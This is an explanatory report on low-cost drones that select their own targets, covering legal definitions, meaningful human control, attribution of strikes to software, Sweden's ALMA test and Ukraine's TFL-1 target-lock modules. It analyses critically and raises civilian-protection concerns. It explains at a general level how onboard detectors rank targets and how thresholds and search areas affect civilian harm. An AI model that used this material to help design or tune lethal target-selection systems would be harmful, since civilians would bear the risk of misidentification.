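# Human control over low-cost drones that choose their own targets, and how strikes are attributed to software

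## What it means for a drone to choose its own target

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some older weapons fit this definition, including landmines and some of the automatic guns that ships carry against incoming missiles. It now costs little to put the same ability into a small aircraft. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both armies have for about two years flown drones with machine vision, software that picks out objects in a camera image. The software runs on a small computer inside the drone and needs no data link to the ground. One family of these computers, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, retails from $249, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The article describes a strike on 6 July 2026 in the city of Zaporizhzhia in which investigators believe software,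 not a pilot, picked the target.

Whether a person or a program chose the object that a drone hit matters to the law of war and to anyone trying to assign blame, but it is hard to establish afterwards. Part of the difficulty is the word "choose", because software compares sensor data with a stored description and triggers an action when the two match, which is not how a pilot chooses. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, is wary of saying that machines make "decisions". Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Since that is true of every drone, distinguishing one drone from another requires looking at which parts of the attack the software performed.

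### The steps of a strike

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to hitting it a "kill chain". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists among the chain's functions tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to a human operator, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the munition to the target (CNAS 2021). For a small attack drone, the chain has eight steps. Someone chooses an area, and someone launches the drone. The drone must then reach the area (navigation). A person or a program must scan it for objects (search) and assign what the camera shows to an object class, such as "truck" or "propane tank" (recognition). Target selection is the choice of one particular object to attack. The final approach and the detonation follow.

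Navigation and selection are both easy to confuse with target recognition. In visual navigation, a drone finds its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. This takes a camera, a computer and a library of images, much as target recognition does, so the two systems can look alike in a wreck, but visual navigation only works out the drone's position. Selection means choosing which of the recognised targets to attack. Software may outline ten trucks on a pilot's screen and leave the pilot to pick one, so that the software recognises the trucks but the pilot selects the target. If the software goes straight on to attack one of the ten, it has done both.

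Four kinds of drone differ in who performs which step:

| Step | Piloted drone | Drone with target lock | Drone sent to fixed coordinates | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of area | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Launch | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Navigation | Person | Person, often with software | Software | Software |
| Search | Person | Person | Nobody | Software |
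| Recognition | Person | Person, sometimes with software | Nobody | Software |
| Target selection | Person, during flight | Person, during flight | Person, before launch | Software |
| Final approach | Person | Software | Software | Software |
| Detonation | Person or fuse | Fuse | Fuse | Fuse |

Some real weapons don't fit neatly into one column of the table, and some can switch columns in flight. Target lock is software that keeps a drone aimed at an object a person has already chosen, usually for the last seconds of flight. Both armies in Ukraine now use it routinely. A drone sent to coordinates will hit whatever is there when it arrives, but a person chose the location. With an autonomous weapon, a person chooses an area and a category of target, and the weapon selects the particular object.

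Jamming, the transmission of radio noise to cut a drone off from its pilot or from satellite positioning, gives armies a clear motive to let drones choose their own targets. Hindustan Times reports that Russia and Ukraine both jam the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and later used groups of drones that relay one another's signals, while Ukraine concentrated on onboard software. With target lock, losing the link in the last seconds no longer matters, but pilots still need a working video feed until they choose the target. A drone sent to coordinates needs no link to a pilot, but it will miss anything that has moved. Letting software find and select the target removes both limits. A drone without a control link also does not reveal where its operators are.

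Outlook India (2026), an Indian news magazine, points out that a drone that resists jamming is not necessarily autonomous, because it can navigate unaided to an area where an operator still has to approve the target. The desire to resist jamming still matters for human control, because the link that an enemy can jam is also the link through which a person could call off the attack.

### Two definitions, and the trouble with loops

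The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select and apply force to one or more targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, speed or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet this definition, so mines count. The definition explicitly excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, such as flying to fixed coordinates, or in locking on to a target that someone defined beforehand. The ICRC is worried that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set off the strike, or precisely when and where.

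The US Department of Defense uses similar words in Directive 3000.09, which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full definition, which explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override but that need no further input to attack. The January 2023 text keeps the 2012 definition almost unchanged, although Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it drops the word "human" before "operator". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, explains that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the machine's sophistication.

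The directive also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American law and security website Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks seen by reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Under the directive, one can argue that a person selected the group, but a drone that picks one tank out of several would probably still meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, since nobody chose that tank. An earlier text of the directive, which the US Department of Defense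 replaced in 2023, covered a similar case. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its communications, for example through jamming, it was not to select and engage targets that no authorised operator had already selected.

Much of the public debate is framed in terms of loops rather than the definitions in these texts. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack without that person's approval, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks unless the person steps in, and "out of the loop" otherwise. Just Security matches the first two roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories, but as Outlook India notes, the terms are not universally agreed legal classifications. States had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons to which the terms could be tied, and the text that governments agreed on in Geneva in September 2026 was still unpublished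 in early October.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, who can intervene while the drone carries out the whole mission. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the same drone can run under either rule. "In the loop" also doesn't specify how much the operator understands, so it includes someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on and controls very little.

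### Meaningful human control

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, places three duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive relative to the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to protect civilians, including verifying the target and, in certain circumstances, cancelling or suspending the attack.

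All three call for judgement about a particular situation, and a weapon that selects its own target forces people to make that judgement early. In the ICRC's view, commanders must assess at the moment of activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. That may be possible for a warship on the open sea. But most objects are civilian and become military objectives only through their use or circumstances. A target profile based on shape or heat captures these poorly, so a person has to know what a truck, for example, is being used for.

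Meaningful human control means that people know enough about an attack, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for it. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) criticised the British government's position. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", while a 2011 Ministry of Defence note called it "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and said this could be entirely legal. The two statements were compatible because someone always sets some parameters of a mission, and that could count as "human control". Article 36 considered this insufficient and asked for three things in every individual attack: adequate information for the operator and planners about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target,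 and the likely effects; a positive human action to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome.

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly. It was a major theme in May 2014, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, first met on the subject. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*.

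Article 36 (2016) later expanded the idea to include technology that is predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, and a potential for timely intervention after launch. Its most useful argument is that, in surroundings of equal complexity, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable and gives its user less control, because people and objects come and go and the commander's own intentions may change. The group also feared that autonomy would stretch the legal notion of "an attack" until one human judgement covered a long series of strikes. A cheap drone that destroys itself on impact can strike only once, so the main worries for such weapons are how wide the search area is and how old the information was at launch.

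*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of control on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A drunk driver fails this test at the moment of the crash but is still responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. The paper extends both ideas from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

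Their tracking condition requires the system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". For example, the system would have to register whether children were at the target and change its behaviour accordingly. One correct result is little evidence that it would. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error until someone examined how it worked. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon could likewise hit the right thing on a test range for the wrong reason.

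The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have in the world. That same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if, for example, the programmers know the software's weaknesses but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the software.

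Under this account, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, can satisfy both conditions. The attack is then a crime committed under meaningful human control, which makes it possible to hold someone responsible. Scholars also disagree about when humans must exercise control. Some, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a human operator must make a decision close in time to each attack. Others think a commander who follows proper targeting procedures before launch can keep enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control need not be close in time or space, but they doubt that commanders currently understand the systems well enough for procedures alone to provide enough control.

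The standard objection is that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to apply. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) recorded broad agreement among government experts that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control must remain, but much less clarity about anything further. The experts did not agree on what people were supposed to control. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to use the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", so it might refer to whole weapon systems, their critical functions or single attacks.

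Article 36 replied that critics who fixate on the adjective miss the point. "Appropriate", "sufficient" and "effective" are no clearer until somebody spells out the elements of control, and the group had always offered the phrase as a way to start that work. This seems a fair reply to those who prefer a different adjective. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as loose, and US diplomats have defended that looseness by saying that the right level varies with the environment. But the reply is of little use to someone who has to assess a particular strike. The philosophical version doesn't remove the difficulty either, because people can still disagree about which moral reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough, as its two proponents acknowledge.

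Before judging whether a person had enough control over an attack, it helps to establish four facts: what the person knew, what they decided, whether they could still stop the attack, and what evidence of this survives. The question about knowledge covers the information Article 36 demands and the understanding that tracing requires. The question about the decision identifies the step at which a person settled something, whether that was one vehicle on a screen or only an area and a category. The question about stopping the attack comes from the duty of precaution. The question about evidence comes from the words "demonstrably and verifiably" in the tracking condition, and from accountability, which has little force if nobody can reconstruct what happened.

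The four kinds of drone differ sharply in what the person using them knows, decides and can stop, and in what evidence may remain. A pilot with a live picture sees the object, chooses it and can usually turn the drone away until the last moment, and a recording may survive on the ground. A pilot using target lock knows and decides just as much, but may be unable to stop the attack once the link fails. A planner who enters coordinates knows what was there when the information was gathered, but cannot respond if a bus has since stopped there. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon without a link knows and decides only the area and the object class, and cannot intervene. The best evidence may then be the mission file, which is carried on the weapon and may be destroyed with it. This file contains the data loaded before launch, such as the route, the terrain images, the object classes and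 the limits of area and time.

### Three kinds of attribution

When investigators say they have attributed a strike, they may mean different things. Attribution to a state or unit identifies who launched the drone. Attribution to a type of weapon identifies the model and perhaps the parts inside it. Attribution to software is the finding that onboard software, not a person, chose the object that was attacked. This finding does not determine blame, since the people who built, loaded and launched the weapon remain answerable for what they did.

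Investigators may know which army sent a drone, and identify the model from a tail fin, without learning anything about who picked the target. Hindustan Times notes that a drone with target lock and a drone that selects its own target can share the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in the software and in whether a person made the final decision. Finding a Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage is therefore weak evidence on its own that the drone chose its target. The lack of an antenna for contacting an operator is stronger evidence, because it rules out a pilot in the last minutes, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need such an antenna either. Files that list what the software was meant to look for are stronger evidence still.

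Even then, investigators may know what a weapon could do but not what it did. Just Security argues that a weapon counts as autonomous only if its users choose to let it act alone, and the same distinction matters equally for evidence. Software that can select targets may have been switched off, or a person may have overruled it. Investigators therefore need some trace of the particular flight, and usually the only place to look is the wreck. Hindustan Times observes that an agreement permitting target lock but banning autonomous selection would depend on this kind of evidence, which tends to turn up only after a strike.

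## The Swedish ALMA test: how a small onboard computer finds and ranks targets

In January 2026 a small drone crossed a snow-covered test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it. No person chose that vehicle. The flight was part of Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA), a programme in which the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors is developing a cheap loitering munition, a drone that can stay over an area until it finds something to attack. Scaleout Systems supplied the software. Researchers at Uppsala University founded the company in 2018 to run machine learning on commercial trucks, and it moved into defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

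The software's maker says that its software chose the target in the ALMA test and has published an account of the steps, so nobody needs wreckage to establish this. That makes the test a good case for examining what people still decide when a drone selects its own target.

### What people decided

People set the limits of the mission and someone pressed a button to start it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The drone then searched for about 200 seconds and finished the whole mission in under 320 seconds. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ* reports that the software chose the engineering vehicle without a direct command from an operator, using target priorities that people had loaded beforehand.

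A pilot stood by throughout the test. The Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* reports that the pilot could have intervened but did not need to, and TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds that the crew kept a continuous connection to the drone. The pilot was therefore "on the loop", supervising the drone, but it still fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

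Tom's Hardware treats the flight as support for Scaleout's claim that the system resists jamming, but the support is only partial. The drone did not need the link because all the processing happened on board, though nobody cut the link to test this. Jamming would also have cut off the standby pilot, who was the main safeguard in the test. The flight shows that the software could finish the job with a person watching, but it did not test the situation armies want such a drone for, when nobody can watch.

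The range was also an easy place to tell military objects from civilian ones. None of these reports mentions a civilian vehicle among the objects that the drone found. If there were none, the software only had to rank military targets against one another and could not have mistaken a civilian vehicle for a military one, which is the mistake that matters most in law.

Most of the public evidence comes from Scaleout, which supplied the software and has an interest in the result. TechRadar reports that BAE Systems Bofors' release about the three-day event, Winter Demo 2026, describes a meeting of roughly 20 start-ups and technology companies but does not mention the strike. The omission casts little doubt on the flight, since a company may have commercial or political reasons to keep quiet about a drone that picks its own targets. The news stories from September 2026 add little evidence, because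 Tom's Hardware and РБК-Україна both credit the same report by the American site Ars Technica.

ALMA is BAE's programme, and headlines about a "NATO drone" overstate NATO's role. DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, gave Scaleout 100,000 euros of development funding, along with training and access to test sites, for a project on aerial reconnaissance. Tom's Hardware notes that the demonstrations came before any NATO procurement order or use in combat.

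### One flight or two

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action*, a post published on 16 February 2026, describes an "arctic strike demonstration" at −18 °C at BTC Karlskoga, a Swedish test site. Tom's Hardware calls this a separate test from the ALMA flight but gives no evidence that there were two. Some details do differ. The post doesn't mention ALMA or BAE. It identifies the aircraft as an Airolit S1 and lists three types of target, which are a command vehicle, a radar vehicle and a TEL (a vehicle that carries and launches missiles). The list doesn't include an armoured engineering vehicle.

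Other details suggest that both accounts describe the same event. Winter Demo 2026 also took place in Karlskoga, a few weeks before the post appeared, and the company's website, Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, places its "ALMA Demo" at that event and describes Arctic conditions. In both accounts, the drone searches for, ranks, approaches and strikes targets without outside computing. The post gives a range of 5 kilometres, which a drone flying at the stated 20 metres a second would cover in 250 seconds, within the 320 seconds the press reports for ALMA. The targets differ, perhaps because the test crew used an engineering vehicle to stand in for a missile launcher.

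The two accounts probably describe the same event, and perhaps the same flight, but no source confirms this, so it is safer to keep their figures separate. The 200 and 320 seconds come from the reports on ALMA. The 30 frames a second, the speed of about 20 metres a second and the model of computer come from the February post, which presents the first two as conditions the software had to cope with, not as measurements of the strike.

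### From an image to a decision

Before any flight, people collect pictures of the objects the software should recognise, draw a box around each one and label its class. A training program then adjusts the model, a large set of numbers, until its boxes and labels match the human ones closely enough. The model learns whatever regularities separate the labelled pictures, without anyone writing a rule for what a radar vehicle looks like. Those regularities need not be the ones a person would use, as when a model identified wolves by the snow behind them.

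In flight, the onboard computer runs each camera image through the model. According to Scaleout, the model outputs an object class, a box marking the object's place in the image, a confidence score and a time. Everything afterwards, including the strike, depends on these four items, which can be the same for a truck full of soldiers and a truck full of displaced families.

*Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026), published by the Portuguese site Pixel Magazine, describes a screen at the demonstration showing a military vehicle's designation next to an identification probability of 89%. This would mean that the software is right 89 times in 100 only if somebody had collected many detections with that score, in similar surroundings, and found that 89% of them were correct. Without such a check, the score only ranks the model's detections from weaker to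 stronger matches, and it can be high even for a kind of object absent from its training data.

The software acts on detections that score above a threshold and ignores or discounts those below it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed targets, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better model.

A single image is weak evidence, so such systems check for agreement across several. A 200-second search at 30 frames a second produces 6,000 images, so a model that drew a false box in only one image out of a thousand would still draw six. Requiring the same object to appear in several consecutive images removes most errors caused by a passing shadow or a blurred frame, but far fewer of those caused by the object's own appearance. If the model mistakes a combine harvester for a missile launcher because the two look alike, it will keep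 making the same mistake in later frames, and the repeated detections will look like confirmation.

Scaleout combines successive sightings in this way to locate an object, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. It reports that single position estimates were off by 0.5% to 5%, while the combined estimate came within one to two metres of the target. These are good figures for location, but they don't measure whether the object was labelled correctly.

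The software then scores every current detection with a weighted formula and ranks them. Scaleout does not publish the weights, but it describes detections that differ in class, number of sightings and confidence, and says that users can configure the criteria for each mission. The top-ranked object becomes the selected target. The ALMA drone selected the engineering vehicle at this step.

Ranking targets can make a recognition error worse. Suppose the software correctly labels an army truck but mistakes a civilian crane for a missile launcher. If launchers rank above trucks, the crane becomes the top target. The higher a class ranks, the more it matters how often the software wrongly puts other objects in it.

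The software's choice of target can also change during the flight. The list changes as new detections arrive and old ones age, and Scaleout says the drone can respond to a more important target that appears mid-mission. If the selected object disappears, behind trees for example, the drone flies to where it last detected the object and keeps scanning. It resumes the approach when a detection there passes a confidence threshold. The post does not explain how the software would distinguish the original vehicle from a similar one nearby. Anyone reconstructing a strike therefore can't assume that the drone hit the object it selected early in the flight.

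### Why a cheap computer is enough

None of this needs a large AI system. A detector only checks each image for a few classes of object and locates any it finds, whereas a chatbot has to handle almost any question. Most of the heavy computing happens on the ground, during training. In flight, the computer repeats the same fixed calculation and only has to finish with one image before the next arrives about 33 milliseconds later. At 20 metres a second, the drone moves roughly 67 centimetres in that time.

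Scaleout reports that its software, using a compact detector from a publicly available series, took about 30 milliseconds per image on a Jetson Orin Nano. Investigators have found boards from the same family in several Russian weapons.

Compact models usually recognise objects less reliably than larger models of the same kind, especially when the objects are distant or partly hidden. A bigger computer would reduce those errors, but it still would not show what a vehicle is being used for.

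Weapons could select their own targets before cheap image recognition existed. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, according to TechRadar. Harpy reacts to a signal that ordinary cars and trucks do not emit, whereas a drone with a camera reacts to shapes, and armies and civilians drive vehicles of much the same shape. The camera drone costs less and can attack more kinds of target, but its reliance on shape also makes it harder to use lawfully where civilians are present.

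### What makes the software wrong

A detector can miss an object or mislabel one. How often it does so depends heavily on how closely the place where it flies resembles its training pictures. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explains that teaching a military system to recognise enemy drones takes thousands of examples that vary in light, weather, angle and sensor. Armies often consider such footage too sensitive to move, so Scaleout has partnered with the French company AI Verse, which makes synthetic training images. These can fill gaps, such as a rare vehicle seen from above in snow, but they contain only the variation their makers thought to include.

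Scaleout's February post says that Arctic surroundings, camouflage and new classes of target will degrade a fixed model's performance over time, and that heavy fog "challenged our object detection models" during the demonstration. According to TecnoAndroid, the company's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, told reporters that a model trained in a desert would not work well in a city.

Fog and camouflage mainly cause a detector to miss targets. Unfamiliar objects are more dangerous to bystanders. A detector can recognize only the classes in its training data, and it has no built-in way to flag an object as new. It may ignore the object or assign it to the closest known class, sometimes with a high score. A model trained on many pictures of tanks but few of farm machines has few examples from which to learn the difference.

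Scaleout's post gives no figure for missed or mislabelled vehicles, and neither do the accounts by Tom's Hardware, TechRadar and TecnoAndroid. The single successful strike doesn't establish how reliable the system is, because at the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate of only 5%. To show at the same confidence level that a weapon succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester would need 59 successes in a row, in conditions like those of its intended use. Even those results would be little evidence of how the weapon performs around civilians if there were none on the range.

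Scaleout deals with ageing models by retraining them constantly. Hellander said in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) that systems without updates "risk losing their relevance when they are needed most". The company uses federated learning, in which each unit trains the model on its own images and shares only the resulting changes. The system then merges these changes and sends the merged update back to every unit. Scaleout says new versions can reach a whole swarm "without manual intervention", and in TecnoAndroid Hellander speaks of several versions within one day or operation.

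This probably makes the software better at recognising a newly painted tank, but it also makes it harder for commanders to know what they are launching. An error rate measured on one version does not automatically apply to the next, and a mistake in one unit's labels could reach all the others through the shared model. The February post doesn't explain who checks the labels or who tests a new version before it flies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control requires at least one person to be in a position to understand what the system can do, which is difficult if the system changes faster than anyone can test it.

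According to Scaleout's brochure *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026), the platform records every version of a model with a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. An investigator who later recovered the model from a drone could use that record to establish which version had flown. The drone also keeps a database of its detections, which it sends to the ground station when it has a link. Under jamming, the database would stay on the drone and could be destroyed with it, as the mission file could.

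### Two military vehicles among fifty civilian ones

Even software with fairly low error rates can flag mostly civilians if they far outnumber soldiers in the area. In an invented example, a drone searches an area with 2 military and 50 civilian vehicles, and its software flags 90% of the military vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones. Over many such searches, it flags an average of 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 military vehicles and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 civilian ones per search, so about 58% of the flagged vehicles are civilian.

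The software in this example is working normally. It is 18 times more likely to flag a military vehicle than a civilian one, but there are 25 times as many civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, about 92% of such searches will flag at least one civilian vehicle. A drone that attacked one of its flagged vehicles at random would hit a civilian one slightly more than half the time. Ranking the flagged vehicles could lower that figure if true targets tend to score higher, or raise it if the ranking favours a class prone to false alarms.

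The result depends on choices people make before launch. The cases below change one thing at a time. All the numbers, including the error rates, are invented and show only the direction and rough size of each effect.

| Invented case | Vehicles present (military / civilian) | Share flagged (military / civilian) | Average number flagged (military / civilian) | Civilian share of flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
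| Starting case | 2 / 50 | 90% / 5% | 1.8 / 2.5 | 58% |
| Higher threshold | 2 / 50 | 70% / 1% | 1.4 / 0.5 | 26% |
| Only distinctive armoured vehicles as a class | 2 / 50 | 90% / 0.5% | 1.8 / 0.25 | 12% |
| Smaller area, away from the main road | 2 / 10 | 90% / 5% | 1.8 / 0.5 | 22% |
| Longer search, with more traffic passing | 2 / 150 | 90% / 5% | 1.8 / 7.5 | 81% |
| Fog that hides military vehicles | 2 / 50 | 50% / 5% | 1.0 / 2.5 | 71% |
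| Military vehicles have already left | 0 / 50 | 90% / 5% | 0 / 2.5 | 100% |

The threshold has a large effect, but in the second case the software misses three military vehicles in ten, up from one in ten in the first. A force that is short of time and has plenty of cheap drones will be tempted to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer targets. A planner who raises a threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 knows that the software will flag fewer objects, but not how many of them will be civilian vehicles, unless someone has measured this in similar surroundings.

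Narrowing the target classes helps most here because few civilian vehicles look like a tank, but this assumes that the two military vehicles do. Against an army that moves its supplies in ordinary trucks, the computer would find few targets unless trucks were on its list, and adding them would make it detect civilian trucks as targets again.

The area and time allowed to a drone matter because they affect how many civilians it meets. Article 36 argued in general terms that a weapon with more room and more time gives its user less control. In the fifth case, for example, tripling the civilian traffic raises the civilian share from 58% to 81% with the same software. A commander can also understand a limit on area or time without knowing anything about machine learning, and can check it against a map and a clock.

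In the last case every flagged vehicle is civilian, although the software is as accurate as before. The error is in the commander's information, which was out of date by the time the drone arrived. A pilot watching a live picture might notice that the column had gone. The software only compares each vehicle with its classes, and unless the mission sets a time limit, it continues until something passes the threshold.

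These settings are a real form of control. Someone who limits a drone to a short search of a field where reconnaissance has just seen armour, and loads a class list without trucks, does a good deal to protect civilians, while someone who launches the same drone over a town for an hour with "vehicle" as its class does very little. Both have set parameters and pressed a button, so when reports on the ALMA test describe an attack as "within human-set parameters", readers can't tell which of the two it resembled. They would need to know the values, and have a reason to think that the person who set them knew what they would lead to.

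It may also be unclear who that person is. A commander would normally set the area and time, but an engineer may have chosen the default threshold months earlier, and the people who assembled the training pictures decided which civilian vehicles the model would learn to ignore. The reports on ALMA attribute the settings only to "humans".

The same software can also be used with a person making the decision. Scaleout built its modules so that the search can run without triggering an approach, in which case the drone sends its detections to the ground team and returns. In the invented example, someone who looked at the 4.3 flagged vehicles and recognised the civilian ones would remove the false alarms before any became a target. That person would need a picture good enough to judge from, enough time to look at it, and a link that works until they decide.

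## Ukraine's target-lock modules: a person picks the target and software completes the attack

Ukraine's army already makes heavy use of drones that complete an attack by software after a person has picked the target. Many of them are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. The video often breaks up shortly before impact, because the drone has dropped behind a hill or because Russian jamming is worst near the target. With target lock, software steers the drone through this last part of the flight.

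One widely sold module, TFL-1, adds a camera and target lock to drones that other firms build. Its maker is The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in 2023. Dozens of manufacturers have integrated the company's modules, according to Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026). Roughly 20 brigades use TFL-1, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*.

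### From the pilot's mark to the impact

As in any other FPV attack, a pilot using TFL-1 flies towards the enemy and searches the video for a target. The pilot then marks one object on the screen. According to Defence Matters, the module's computer takes over the steering once the onboard camera has locked onto the object. If the link then fails, the drone completes the attack, whereas a manually flown drone usually falls out of the sky (DroneXL, 2026). DroneXL also stresses that a human still finds the target and commits to the strike, and that nobody has claimed the drone searches for targets on its own.

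The distance at which pilots can hand control to the software has apparently grown. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, puts it at 400 to 500 metres. In July 2026, DroneXL reported a distance of up to 1,000 metres for a newer drone, even when the target is a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. The Fourth Law's own drone, the Lupynis-10, has a top speed of 80 km/h, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. At that speed, the software would fly the drone for about 22 seconds over 500 metres and 45 seconds over 1,000.

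How much the pilot knows about a target when marking it depends largely on how big it looks in the camera picture. A hypothetical camera has a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view. At 500 metres, the picture spans about 577 metres, so a truck six metres long takes up 13 pixels and a person standing beside it is about one pixel wide. At 100 metres, the same truck takes up 67 pixels. A pilot who marks the truck from 500 metres may know from a reconnaissance drone that it belongs to the Russian army, but can't see from this picture who is standing next to it.

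An army has good reason to want a longer lock range, because it makes the attack harder for jamming to stop. But the pilot then picks the target from a poorer image, and more time passes before impact.

In that time, the lock may slip to another object. Tracking software follows the appearance of whatever the pilot marked and does not need to recognise it. *Latent field tactical suite* (2026), from the software company Latent AI, for example, advertises a tracker that can follow "any object, known or unknown". If smoke hides the marked truck and a similar one emerges, the tracker may continue with the second truck. The drone would then hit a truck that nobody chose. From the crater alone, an investigator could not tell a slipped lock from a pilot's mistake.

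A civilian may also arrive near the target. In 22 seconds, a person can walk about 30 metres and a car at 50 km/h can travel about 300. Software steering towards a truck would not normally react to either. The pilot might notice and turn the drone away if the link still works and the module allows it. If the link is lost, the pilot cannot abort the attack, so nobody can carry out the legal duty to cancel it if it has become unlawful.

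This alone doesn't make target lock worse than older weapons. A gun crew can't recall a shell, which may be in the air just as long, and a piloted drone that loses its link can injure bystanders wherever it comes down. But target lock can switch to another truck mid-flight, which a shell can't do. It is comparable to artillery only to the extent that it stays on the target the person picked, and a hit rate doesn't measure how often it fails to.

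### The company's claims and the price of a hit

The Fourth Law says its modules cost from $150, raise hit rates two to five times and add 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone, according to Hindustan Times. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) reports the same company claims about hit rates and added cost. By February 2026, the company was claiming that the modules raised hit rates two to four times and added around 10% to the cost, according to Defence Matters, which notes that no independent test data has been published.

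The claim that a $150 module adds 10% to 20% to a drone's price holds only for drones that cost between $750 and $1,500. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists the Lupynis-10 with TFL-1 built in at 20,500 hryvnias, or $480. If the module accounts for $150 of that, it adds 45% to the price of the rest of the drone. The claim fits the thermal-imaging version better. Razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* gives that version's price as 48,000 hryvnias, roughly $1,100 at the same exchange rate. Perhaps the module costs much less when a manufacturer builds it in.

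The evidence for the hit rates is thin. RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten launches in a trial all hit their targets, but at the 95% confidence level that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a rate of around 80% in combat. If that figure and the claimed multipliers are both right, pilots without the module hit between 16% and 40% of the time. That range is believable under heavy jamming, but a fair comparison would need similar pilots, targets and jamming with and without the module.

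Even a modest improvement in the hit rate justifies the module's price. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $1,000 drone hits its target 20% of the time, so each hit costs $5,000. If a $150 module doubles the rate to 40%, each hit costs $2,875 and takes half as many flights. The module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate only to 23%.

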